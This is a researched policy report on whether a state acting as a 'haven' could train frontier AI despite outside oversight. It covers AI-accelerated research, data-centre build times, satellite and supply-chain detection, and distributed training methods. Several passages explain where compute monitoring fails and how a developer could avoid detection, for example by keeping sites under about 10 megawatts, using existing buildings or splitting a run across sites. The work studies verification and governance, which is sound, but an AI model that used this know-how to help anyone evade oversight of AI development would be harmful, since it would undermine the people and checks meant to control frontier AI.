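DeepSeek is the best evidence that a team can acquire these skills without hiring from the frontier companies. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution looked at about 200 authors on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China. But DeepSeek could hire from China's huge pool of engineers, and its parent company had run a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips since around 2021. A small host country could buy a similar cluster, but its new team would still need time to practise on it.

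### Could AI do the research instead?

AI already does much of the work that a haven would otherwise have to hire people for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that it still implies individual researchers work more than twice as fast.

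In one test, Claude had to make the training code for a small model run faster. Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Claude can also do some of the troubleshooting that normally takes experience. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, which Anthropic thinks would normally have taken two or three days.

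Staff estimates are less reliable. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. METR (2026) criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for reasons including its small sample and the way it framed the questions. People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

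METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since made the most detailed outside assessment. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks up to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

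Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Their acceleration estimate drops to 1.4 when they include models from all developers, and it covers only well-specified tasks. Still, Anthropic's private view was not very different from its public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the company said in August that AI had not yet doubled its research speed, while the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two.

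Human judgement is still the main thing AI lacks. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life" (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). In another METR test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). For now, AI can replace many of a haven's supporting engineers more easily than the few people who decide what to try.

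### The haven would still need a model and the chips to run it

AI assistance wouldn't help a haven catch up if the leaders had the same assistance or better. By Tadepalli's formula, the shortage of chips alone would slow a haven with 32,500 H100s to about a quarter of Anthropic's speed. If it also had 100 researchers to Anthropic's 2,000, its speed would fall to about 5% of Anthropic's. AI that made up the whole difference in labour would only bring the haven back to about a quarter of Anthropic's speed, because it would still be short of chips.

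Chips may matter even more as AI takes over the research. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's doubling without running short of compute rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. He still thinks compute could hold back progress later.

The best AI research assistants also belong to the companies a haven would compete with. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that AI companies keep stronger models for themselves and estimates that they use roughly 10,000 times more compute on their AIs than outsiders do. The companies could refuse to serve a haven, or Washington could order them to. The haven would then depend on open-weight models, which are some months behind. But if an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview in 2027, a small team could have roughly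 the help that Anthropic's researchers had in March 2026. That could be enough to reach a fixed threshold of dangerous capability, even if frontier models had improved further by then.

Running many such assistants takes a lot of compute. In an Anthropic experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23%. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. At $2 per H100-hour, that is about eleven H100s per agent. If this is typical, a thousand agents working around the clock would occupy about a third of the 32,500 H100s that a haven needs for its training run.

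Automation would therefore make a haven less dependent on people, whom most governments struggle to stop at the border, and more dependent on chips.

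## How long does a large AI data centre take to build, and who would notice?

A haven with chips and engineers would still need a building with power and cooling. The fastest American builder reached a gigawatt a little over a year after starting work on the site, and others need up to about three and a half years. Satellite images show a project of that size almost from the first day. A 50-megawatt site inside an existing building could be training a model within months, and foreign governments might not notice it.

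### From land to a running cluster

A data centre can take more than four years to build, counting from the purchase of the land, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data-centre forecasts, and don't take a project very seriously until it has at least two of the three things a builder secures first: land, permits and a source of power.

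Permits can delay even a rich company. Oracle wanted to power a campus in New Mexico with gas turbines, but state officials postponed their review after receiving about 7,155 public comments. Oracle switched to fuel cells, which still needed a new gas pipeline, and the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land. Oracle had promised delivery in the first half of 2027, and Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect 2029. A haven's government could approve such a project, which may be its biggest advantage as a place to build.

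A grid connection takes seven to ten years in several American metropolitan areas, so many builders generate their own power. At least three of Stargate's seven American sites will have their own gas plants (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate*, 2026). But large gas turbines are scarce too. GE Vernova is taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). Siemens Energy quotes delivery times of three years or more (Penrod, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, 2026) and thinks high demand could last through 2035 (Penrod, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*, 2026).

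Every large site also needs transformers, which change the voltage between the power lines or generators and the building. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the Connection* (2025) gives average waits in mid-2025 of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 143 weeks for those that connect a power plant to the grid. Switchgear, which isolates faults, took 44 weeks. By May 2026, PwC analysts were quoting up to four years for high-capacity transformers (pv magazine, 2026). Smaller transformers for local distribution have become easier to get, according to Power Magazine.

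The waits for these items can overlap. Experienced companies order transformers and switchgear while still planning the site, and commonly pay 10% to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue for on-site power equipment. Some quietly buy from Chinese manufacturers, who can deliver sooner. Others order prefabricated modules, so that a factory can assemble the power and cooling equipment while a crew prepares the ground.

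A data centre's shell can go up quickly, but equipping it takes longer. In March 2025 DataOne, a developer with no record of building data centres in the United States, promised a 50-megawatt building in New Jersey in four months. The walls went up very fast, but late deliveries added two months, and installing the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer than planned. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the full 50 megawatts took ten or eleven months, which they still consider very fast.

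Builders install the chips last because they are the most expensive part and lose value while idle. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that about three months pass between the sale of a chip and its first use. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* points out that no supplier could fill a gigawatt data centre from stock, so developers have to order chips earlier for a very large site. Finally, engineers commission the site by testing the power, cooling and network under load. On a large campus they do this building by building, so the first buildings can be used to train models while the last are still foundations.

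### How fast have builders gone?

Epoch AI measures build times using three dates: the first visible clearing or construction, the first sign that the site is operating, and the day its total power supply, including cooling, reaches a gigawatt. The dates come from permits, company statements and satellite images. When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, provided the cooling and power equipment is in place by then.

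Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power capacity. All the sites were American, and several of the dates were still projections. The one-year figure was xAI's own target for Colossus 2 in Memphis.

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, missed that target, but not by much. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing, next to an existing building, to 28 February 2025 and estimates 490 megawatts of IT power in early April 2026 and 946 megawatts by mid-June. With cooling and other overheads, the site must have passed a gigawatt between those two dates, 13 to 15 months after it started.

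| Site | First computing | Later progress |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis (existing warehouse) | 4 months | About 300 MW in the end |
| DataOne, New Jersey | 7 months (25 MW) | 50 MW after 10 or 11 months |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (one existing building) | 8 months (239 MW) | 946 MW after 15 months |
| Huawei, Horinger | 20 months (42 MW) | 170 MW after 34 months |
| Khazna, Ajman (UAE) | First phase due after 26 months | 100 MW planned |

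The best-known record is Colossus 1, which xAI built in 122 days. xAI saved months by putting the cluster in an existing warehouse, although OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* describes it as built "from scratch". It also used temporary gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. For Colossus 2, it placed turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get them approved faster.

Announced dates are a poor guide to when a data centre will be finished. In April 2026 the Financial Times and SynMax, a satellite analytics company, found that about 40% of American sites due that year were at risk of slipping by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies behind the sites denied it. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say their own forecast for sites that the largest cloud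 companies build for themselves had moved by only about 1% in six months. SynMax and SemiAnalysis both sell tracking data. Their findings could both be right, because SemiAnalysis had never believed many of the announced dates.

A country without a large construction industry would probably take longer. The Ajman project gives some idea of how much longer, although the UAE has a large construction industry and plenty of money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared statements by the developer, Khazna, with images of the site. In October 2024 Khazna promised to have the site running by the third quarter of 2025. The following April it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month showed unfinished foundations. It also moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

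Small states would have to bring in electricians, pipefitters and heavy cranes, and might need to strengthen a port or a road to move transformers that weigh hundreds of tonnes. Prefabricated modules reduce the skilled work on site, and a foreign contractor could supply the remaining labour if its own government allowed it. Fast permits would offset some of the delay. Two to four years seems a reasonable guess for a gigawatt data centre in a country like Paraguay, and about a year for a new 50-megawatt building, if the power equipment is already on order.

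### Finding a site and estimating its size

Analysts looking for a data centre usually start with a news story, a permit or a company announcement, and seldom find one by looking at random satellite pictures. For example, Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. It then recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

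Three features distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top, sit around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the walls. A substation connects the site to the grid, though in China and the Gulf it may be indoors.

The cooling units also show roughly how much computing the building can hold, since nearly all of its electricity turns into heat. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to work out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, size and number of fans. It multiplies this by the number of units and divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get the IT power.

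Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used a model to estimate their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual rule, within 1% of the estimate.

Most estimates of a data centre's power capacity are rough. The results from Epoch AI's model ranged from 77% to 118% of the other figures available for comparison, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of the same data. Its more cautious claim is that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If it estimates 200 megawatts for a site, the real figure is probably between about 140 and 280. Some errors are larger. Epoch AI once got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it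 had mistaken one type of cooler for another. In April 2026 it halved its estimate of the operating capacity at Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, after a post by Oracle implied a lower number.

Power is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity. A 50-megawatt site could run 26,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to match 46,000 H100s. Analysts usually guess the chip type from what the owner has been buying, which would be difficult with a secretive owner in a new country.

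Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Its estimate was 44% in September and about 15% a year earlier. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, because the database leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and has a minimum size. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives the usual minimum as roughly 100 megawatts at full size, with a lower minimum outside the United States.

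### Is the site running, and who is using it?

Installed coolers don't prove that a site is in use. SynMax flew a drone with a thermal camera over a 50-megawatt building in Vineland, New Jersey, whose reported start date was October 2025. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* reports that the cooling units across the roof were uniformly cold. A haven could keep drones out of its airspace, but satellites don't need access to it. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, can make out details about 3.5 metres across.

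Ordinary satellite images can also sometimes show that a data centre is operating. Epoch AI used water vapour above the cooling towers, cars parked outside and coloured smears on the fans to conclude that buildings at Horinger were operating. The smears appear because a satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, and the fan blades move in between.

Images do not show what the chips are calculating, or for whom. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. For example, the public knows from announcements, not images, that Anthropic has used Colossus 2 since June 2026. A site's purpose can also change. According to GlobeSt, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio began as an ordinary data centre in 2017 and switched to frontier AI in early 2025. Bitcoin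 mines would be an even better disguise because they already have strong grid connections and rows of fans. Some in the United States can draw up to 500 megawatts.

### Below 10 megawatts

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) looked for the size at which each method of detecting AI data centres fails. They conclude that outsiders can still detect most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, but that detection gets sharply worse below that size.

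A 10-megawatt site needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A one-megawatt site's coolers look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In a test of one researcher's image classifier, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt threshold rests on this single study.

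Epoch AI is more pessimistic and says that sites under 100 megawatts are already hard to find. The two claims are about different tasks. Recognising a data centre in a picture of the right place is easier than searching a whole country for one. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could pick out even very large sites without knowing where to look, and warns that smaller ones in existing buildings may have no distinctive features.

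However, a small country is easier to search. Commercial satellite images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so covering Luxembourg once would cost about $39,000 and covering Paraguay about $6 million. An analyst could save most of that by checking only land near high-voltage power lines. High-resolution images cost many times more, but a government with its own satellites wouldn't have to buy them.

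A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 27 megawatts of IT power on GB200s, well above the 10-megawatt threshold. A patient developer could stay below it by spreading the same run over a full year, which would take about 3,200 chips and less than 7 megawatts. Splitting the run between several small sites would make each one even harder to spot.

Deliberately hiding a data centre also makes it less likely to be noticed. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, three times as many as the 90-day run needs, but they can't rule it out.

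### Orders, loans and people

Purchase records may reveal a planned data centre before any ground is cleared. A buyer who wants a large turbine must pay to reserve one years ahead from one of a few manufacturers, most of them in the United States, Germany or Japan. The governments of those countries could ask the manufacturers who is buying. They would learn less if the buyer ordered from China.

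*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests collecting information from data-centre suppliers more generally, because a site contains many specialised parts besides chips. Customs records can also help, though a host that wanted secrecy wouldn't share its own. Tracing the chips is not fully reliable. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the company that owns them. Much of the rest belongs to Chinese firms or known smaller companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million could remain unaccounted for, enough for thirty 90-day runs at once.

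Lenders and investors also demand details. SpaceX disclosed the number of chips in each part of Colossus 2, and their power, in the documents for its stock market listing. A state that paid for the whole project itself could avoid disclosing such details.

People who work on a data centre can also reveal information about it. An executive's LinkedIn post revealed the late deliveries in New Jersey. A gigawatt site employs thousands of builders, while a 50-megawatt retrofit employs far fewer, and they may think they are working on an ordinary data centre.

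Electricity use is the most obvious sign of a large data centre inside the host country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes that inspectors visit any building with unusually high consumption. In a country as small as Albania, the power company would almost certainly notice a 50-megawatt site. But foreign officials would need the host government's help to see the meter readings, and a country acting as a haven has chosen not to cooperate.

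### How much warning would governments get?

Imagery can give eight months' warning or more of a gigawatt site, but at most about four months' warning of a small site in an existing building. The table counts months from the start of work and treats the first frontier-sized model as finished at 10^26 FLOP. The 50-megawatt site is in an industrial building that already has a grid connection, like the one in Mo i Rana, and is assumed to take four months to build, as Colossus 1 did. New coolers, the first sign visible from outside, appear halfway through that work.

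| | Large site at Colossus 2's pace | Large site at Horinger's pace | 50 MW in an existing building |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outdoor sign | Month 0 (land clearing) | Month 0 (land clearing) | Month 2 (new coolers) |
| Seller delivers the first chips | Month 5 | Month 17 | Month 1 |
| First chips running | Month 8 | Month 20 | Month 4 |
| 10^26 FLOP finished | Month 8 | Months 25 to 28 | Month 6 |
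| Longest warning from imagery | 8 months | 25 to 28 months | 4 months |

The first 239 megawatts at Colossus 2 could have finished such a run in about eleven days, so the relevant date is when the first hall opens, not when the site reaches a gigawatt. A haven would probably build more slowly than xAI. That would give outsiders more warning of a large site, but at the small one much of the extra time would go into indoor work that satellites can't see.

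These build times are also the longest warning anyone could get. Free low-resolution satellite images arrive about every three days, weather permitting, so cleared land could be noticed soon. But a data centre in an old factory would be noticed only if someone saw the coolers and asked why they were there. Otherwise, outsiders may first learn of the project from the finished model.

Eight months would give the United States time to block chip sales and put pressure on the host country. The Commerce Department could stop sales to the buyer by letter within days. If the site were built at Colossus 2's pace, the department would have about five months before the first chips arrived, and after that it could still block chips for later halls. Malaysia's quick compliance in November 2026 suggests that pressure on the host can work.

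Joint sanctions by many countries, or a new inspection treaty, would normally take longer than eight months to agree. Governments would first have to establish that the building was for AI and that its owner planned to break a rule. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen once somebody detects a violation.

At the 50-megawatt site, the chips would already be inside by the time the coolers appeared. An export ban could then block replacement chips and a second site, but it could not prevent the first model. Governments would have two to four months to persuade the host country to switch off the power, or to attempt sabotage or an attack, which few would consider against a friendly state. For a site this small, a record of who bought 18,000 GB200s and where they went would be more useful than any satellite image.

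## Could training be spread over many sites and countries?

A company can now train one model across several distant data centres without laying special cables, with little loss of speed or quality at the scales tested so far. This would help a haven that had enough chips but too little power in any one place, and it would make the work harder to detect from outside. Because training across many sites usually takes more chips than training at one, it would not help a haven that was short of them.

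### Why distance slows training

At each training step, groups of chips split a batch of text between them, and each group works out how to change every parameter so that the model predicts that group's share of the text better. These proposed changes are called the gradient. The groups then average their gradients and update their copies of the model in the same way. No chip can start the next step until the slowest one has finished.

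The traffic is heavy because a gradient contains one number for every parameter. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the links that data centres use to carry it. Chips in one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in one building exchange tens of gigabytes per second, with delays of a few millionths of a second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, thousands of times slower.

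Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 over such connections in the ordinary way. The model has 671 billion parameters, and its 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, in batches of 63 million, make about 235,000 steps. At each step a participant has to send one full set of 32-bit numbers and receive another:

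2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days.

All the steps together would take about 5,000 years, even if the calculations themselves took no time.

### DiLoCo, step by step

DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, reduces the traffic by letting the copies of the model drift apart for a while. One round works like this:

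1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, such as 100, without contacting the others. These are the inner steps.
3. Each site calculates how far every parameter has moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites average these movements.
5. They apply the average to the model they all started from. This is the outer step, and it includes momentum, which means that it partly continues in the direction of earlier rounds.
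6. The next round begins from the resulting model.

With 500 inner steps, the sites communicate 500 times less often, and the 5,000 years fall to about ten. The DiLoCo paper reports only a small loss of quality at that setting.

The loss grows with the number of sites, because copies of the model that train on different data learn different things, and their average can be worse than any of them. Epoch AI concludes from experiments by Zachary Charles and colleagues (2025) that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one site to produce an equally good model, but no one has tested anywhere near that many sites.

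Newer results are more encouraging. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, trained models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters on eight separate groups of chips. On standard tests, all three did about as well as models trained in the ordinary way.

### Smaller messages, sent in the background

Developers can also compress what the sites send each other by rounding the numbers to fewer bits or sending only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) did both in *Covenant-72B*. Their software divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes from each block, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position. This made the messages more than 146 times smaller. Compression makes each update less accurate, so the software kept the part it hadn't sent and added most of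 it to the next round's changes.

Plain DiLoCo still leaves the chips idle while they exchange updates. During the 2024 INTELLECT-1 run, the chips worked for about 38 minutes and then waited for about 8. Streaming DiLoCo avoids most of the waiting by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging one fragment at a time while training continues. The updates arrive slightly out of date, which seems to do little harm if the delay is short. Epoch AI estimates that streaming, DiLoCo and 4-bit numbers together reduce the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold.

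Another approach doesn't require the sites' models to match exactly after each round. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), the sites average their models in the background and wait only for a quick exchange in pairs, or not at all. A broken connection weakens the averaging but doesn't stop the round. In tests on models with up to about a billion parameters, the chips spent much more of their time working, and the models learned about as well as with DiLoCo or slightly less well.

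### Splitting the model itself

All these methods require each site to hold a complete copy of the model. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 take up 1.3 terabytes, far more than a home computer's graphics card can store.

Pipeline parallelism removes this requirement by giving each site a few of the model's layers. A site processes the data, passes its intermediate results to the site with the next layers, and later receives corrections back from that site. This method works better for large models than for small ones. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic but quadruples the calculation, so the chips spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

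Pluralis Research, a start-up, compresses these intermediate results about a hundredfold. Its system still trained only 63% as efficiently as a central cluster of H100s with the same computing capacity would have. A pipeline also runs no faster than its slowest stage, so the organiser has to keep every stage supplied with working machines. No contributor receives the whole model, which would appeal to a company worried about theft.

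### Why reinforcement learning spreads more easily

In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into generating answers, which machines can do separately. Each machine runs a copy of the model on a problem, a program scores the answer, and the text goes back to the chips that update the model. A 10,000-token answer is about 40 kilobytes. The updated weights are much larger (64 gigabytes for a 32-billion-parameter model), but each machine can receive them in the background while it keeps using a version that is a few updates old.

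Prime Intellect, another start-up, tried this with INTELLECT-2, which it began training in April 2025 (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 409*). More than 800 machines generated answers to train QwQ-32B, an existing open-weight model, and used about four times as much compute as the chips that updated it. Some of this compute was wasted because the system discarded groups of answers that gave the model nothing to learn from.

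*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though spreading the training over many sites may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2's successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

### One company with several large data centres

Kryś and colleagues call a training run "distributed" if one organisation coordinates it across several data centres, and "decentralised" if many contributors supply the chips and nobody is in central control. Both use the same methods, but a government that wants to regulate them would deal with a few large owners in a distributed run and perhaps hundreds of small ones in a decentralised run.

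Large companies already train across several sites. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, although neither has published how far apart its sites were. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies to connect its data centres.

A company with enough fibre between its sites doesn't need DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a 10-gigawatt run on 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. A dedicated 4,800-kilometre cable joins the sites, which average their gradients after every step, as they would in one building. Each step takes about five seconds. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the cable, and the whole exchange takes about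 220 milliseconds, so a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

However, each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable. This method therefore suits an owner who has sites on one continent and can get permission to dig. Epoch AI expects companies to keep preferring single campuses while they can find enough power, because a single campus is more reliable and can support any training method invented later.

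Google's Decoupled DiLoCo needs much less bandwidth. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed. A central program collects one fragment of the model at a time from whichever learners are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and returns the updated fragment. If a learner fails, the others keep training.

Douillard (2026) reports that Google used a method called Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centres can roughly provide, and the run was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. This is the best evidence so far that a well-equipped company can train across distant sites without its own fibre network, but the model was small by frontier standards. The longest run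 in the technical paper trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Google's most impressive figures come from simulations. With eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second where ordinary training needed 198. Douillard and colleagues also simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. With the chips divided among eight learners, 88% of the cluster's capacity went to useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can continue without the failed chips and 27% for ordinary training that has to stop when chips fail.

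### Many contributors who pool their chips

The runs below pooled chips from separate contributors over the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the compute figure for Covenant-72B. The figure for Consilience is an estimate based on its parameter count and number of training tokens.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Contributors |
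|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Up to 14 sites with 8 H100s each |
| Consilience 40B (Nous Research) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | About 3 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | About 17 at a time, with at least 8 B200s each |
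| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research) | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP | About 60 at a time, mostly with consumer GPUs |

The earlier models were weak. On MMLU, where random guessing scores about 25%, INTELLECT-1 scored 33% and Consilience 24%. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says the Consilience run proved that the method worked, and announces a move to training several models in parallel.

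Covenant-72B did much better, scoring 67%. That is slightly more than Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much data. In each round the chips trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged updates for only 70 seconds, so they were training about 94.5% of the time. At least 70 participants contributed over the course of the run. Each had to provide a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, so a home computer was not enough. Seventeen such servers have the capacity of about 340 H100s, roughly 1% of what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

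Pluralis-8B is closer to the popular idea of volunteers training a model at home. Although contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run, the model learned almost as well as one trained centrally. But the whole network did only as much useful work as 23 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. It also depended heavily on Pluralis, which decided who could join and supplied more than 40 of the roughly 105 machines working at any time, including all those for the first and last stages.

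A project later that summer replaced the shared run with a contest. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, participants took turns improving an 8.6-billion-parameter model between June and August 2026, and each measurably better version became the new starting point. Of 2,163 attempts, 203 succeeded. The model's reported MMLU score is 75%, higher than Covenant-72B's, but nobody has reproduced it, and the developers have not documented whether test questions were in the training data. Each participant trained separately, so the contest doesn't show that people can combine their chips for a bigger run.

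These networks can also split. Covenant-72B ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own cryptocurrency, TAO. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, a month after publishing the model, and that TAO lost 15% of its value. Covenant AI's founder accused Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, of trying to regain control over the company's part of the network. Steeves is one of the people behind Teutonic, which runs on that part. Such a dispute is mildly reassuring for a government because it shows that a supposedly leaderless network can have identifiable people in charge.

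### Could pooled runs catch up with the frontier?

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled training runs used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The compute used in pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thought the methods could probably work at frontier scale, but that the networks were unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

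Epoch AI compared pooled training networks with two older networks. Folding@home, which uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. At that speed, a network could complete about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin miners have equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips would allow a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. From these cases, Epoch AI concluded that pooled networks might grow 30 to 3,000 times larger. The Folding@home figure probably overstates what such a network could do in training, since protein simulation is a very different task and, as Kryś and colleagues warn, the speeds are not directly comparable.

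The compute gap now looks smaller, mainly because the estimate of frontier compute has fallen. Covenant-72B used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4. But most of Anthropic's 2026 releases needed no more than 10^26 FLOP, which is only about 200 times what Covenant-72B used. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be about 2,000 times larger than Covenant-72B's.

Pooled runs seem likely to reach 10^26 FLOP later than the end of 2027, which is roughly when they would get there if they grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level. Covenant-72B used no more compute than the biggest runs Epoch AI had already counted, and Pluralis-8B used about a sixteenth as much. To finish 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a network would need nearly 100 times as many chips as Covenant-72B had, and more to make up for the loss of quality. Renting them would cost at least $90 million, which would be hard to raise from people who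 expect payment in a volatile cryptocurrency. The leading companies would also have better training methods by then, so the same amount of compute might not produce a frontier model.

### What a haven would gain

A haven would gain most from the methods that large companies use, because it could build or rent a few sizeable sites and manage them as one. Using several sites would make electricity easier to find. Iceland's power company has recently signed data-centre contracts of 12 megawatts. A site that size is too small for a 90-day frontier-sized run, but four or five could split the work. In Norway, a developer could use several buildings that already have grid connections instead of waiting for one large connection.

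A training run spread over separate sites would also survive interruptions better. With Google's method, a power cut or drone strike at one site would slow the run but not stop it. The UAE may already be moving in this direction with the later phases of its 5-gigawatt campus. Smaller sites are harder to recognise in satellite images, although each one adds another building crew, power contract and set of deliveries that someone might notice.

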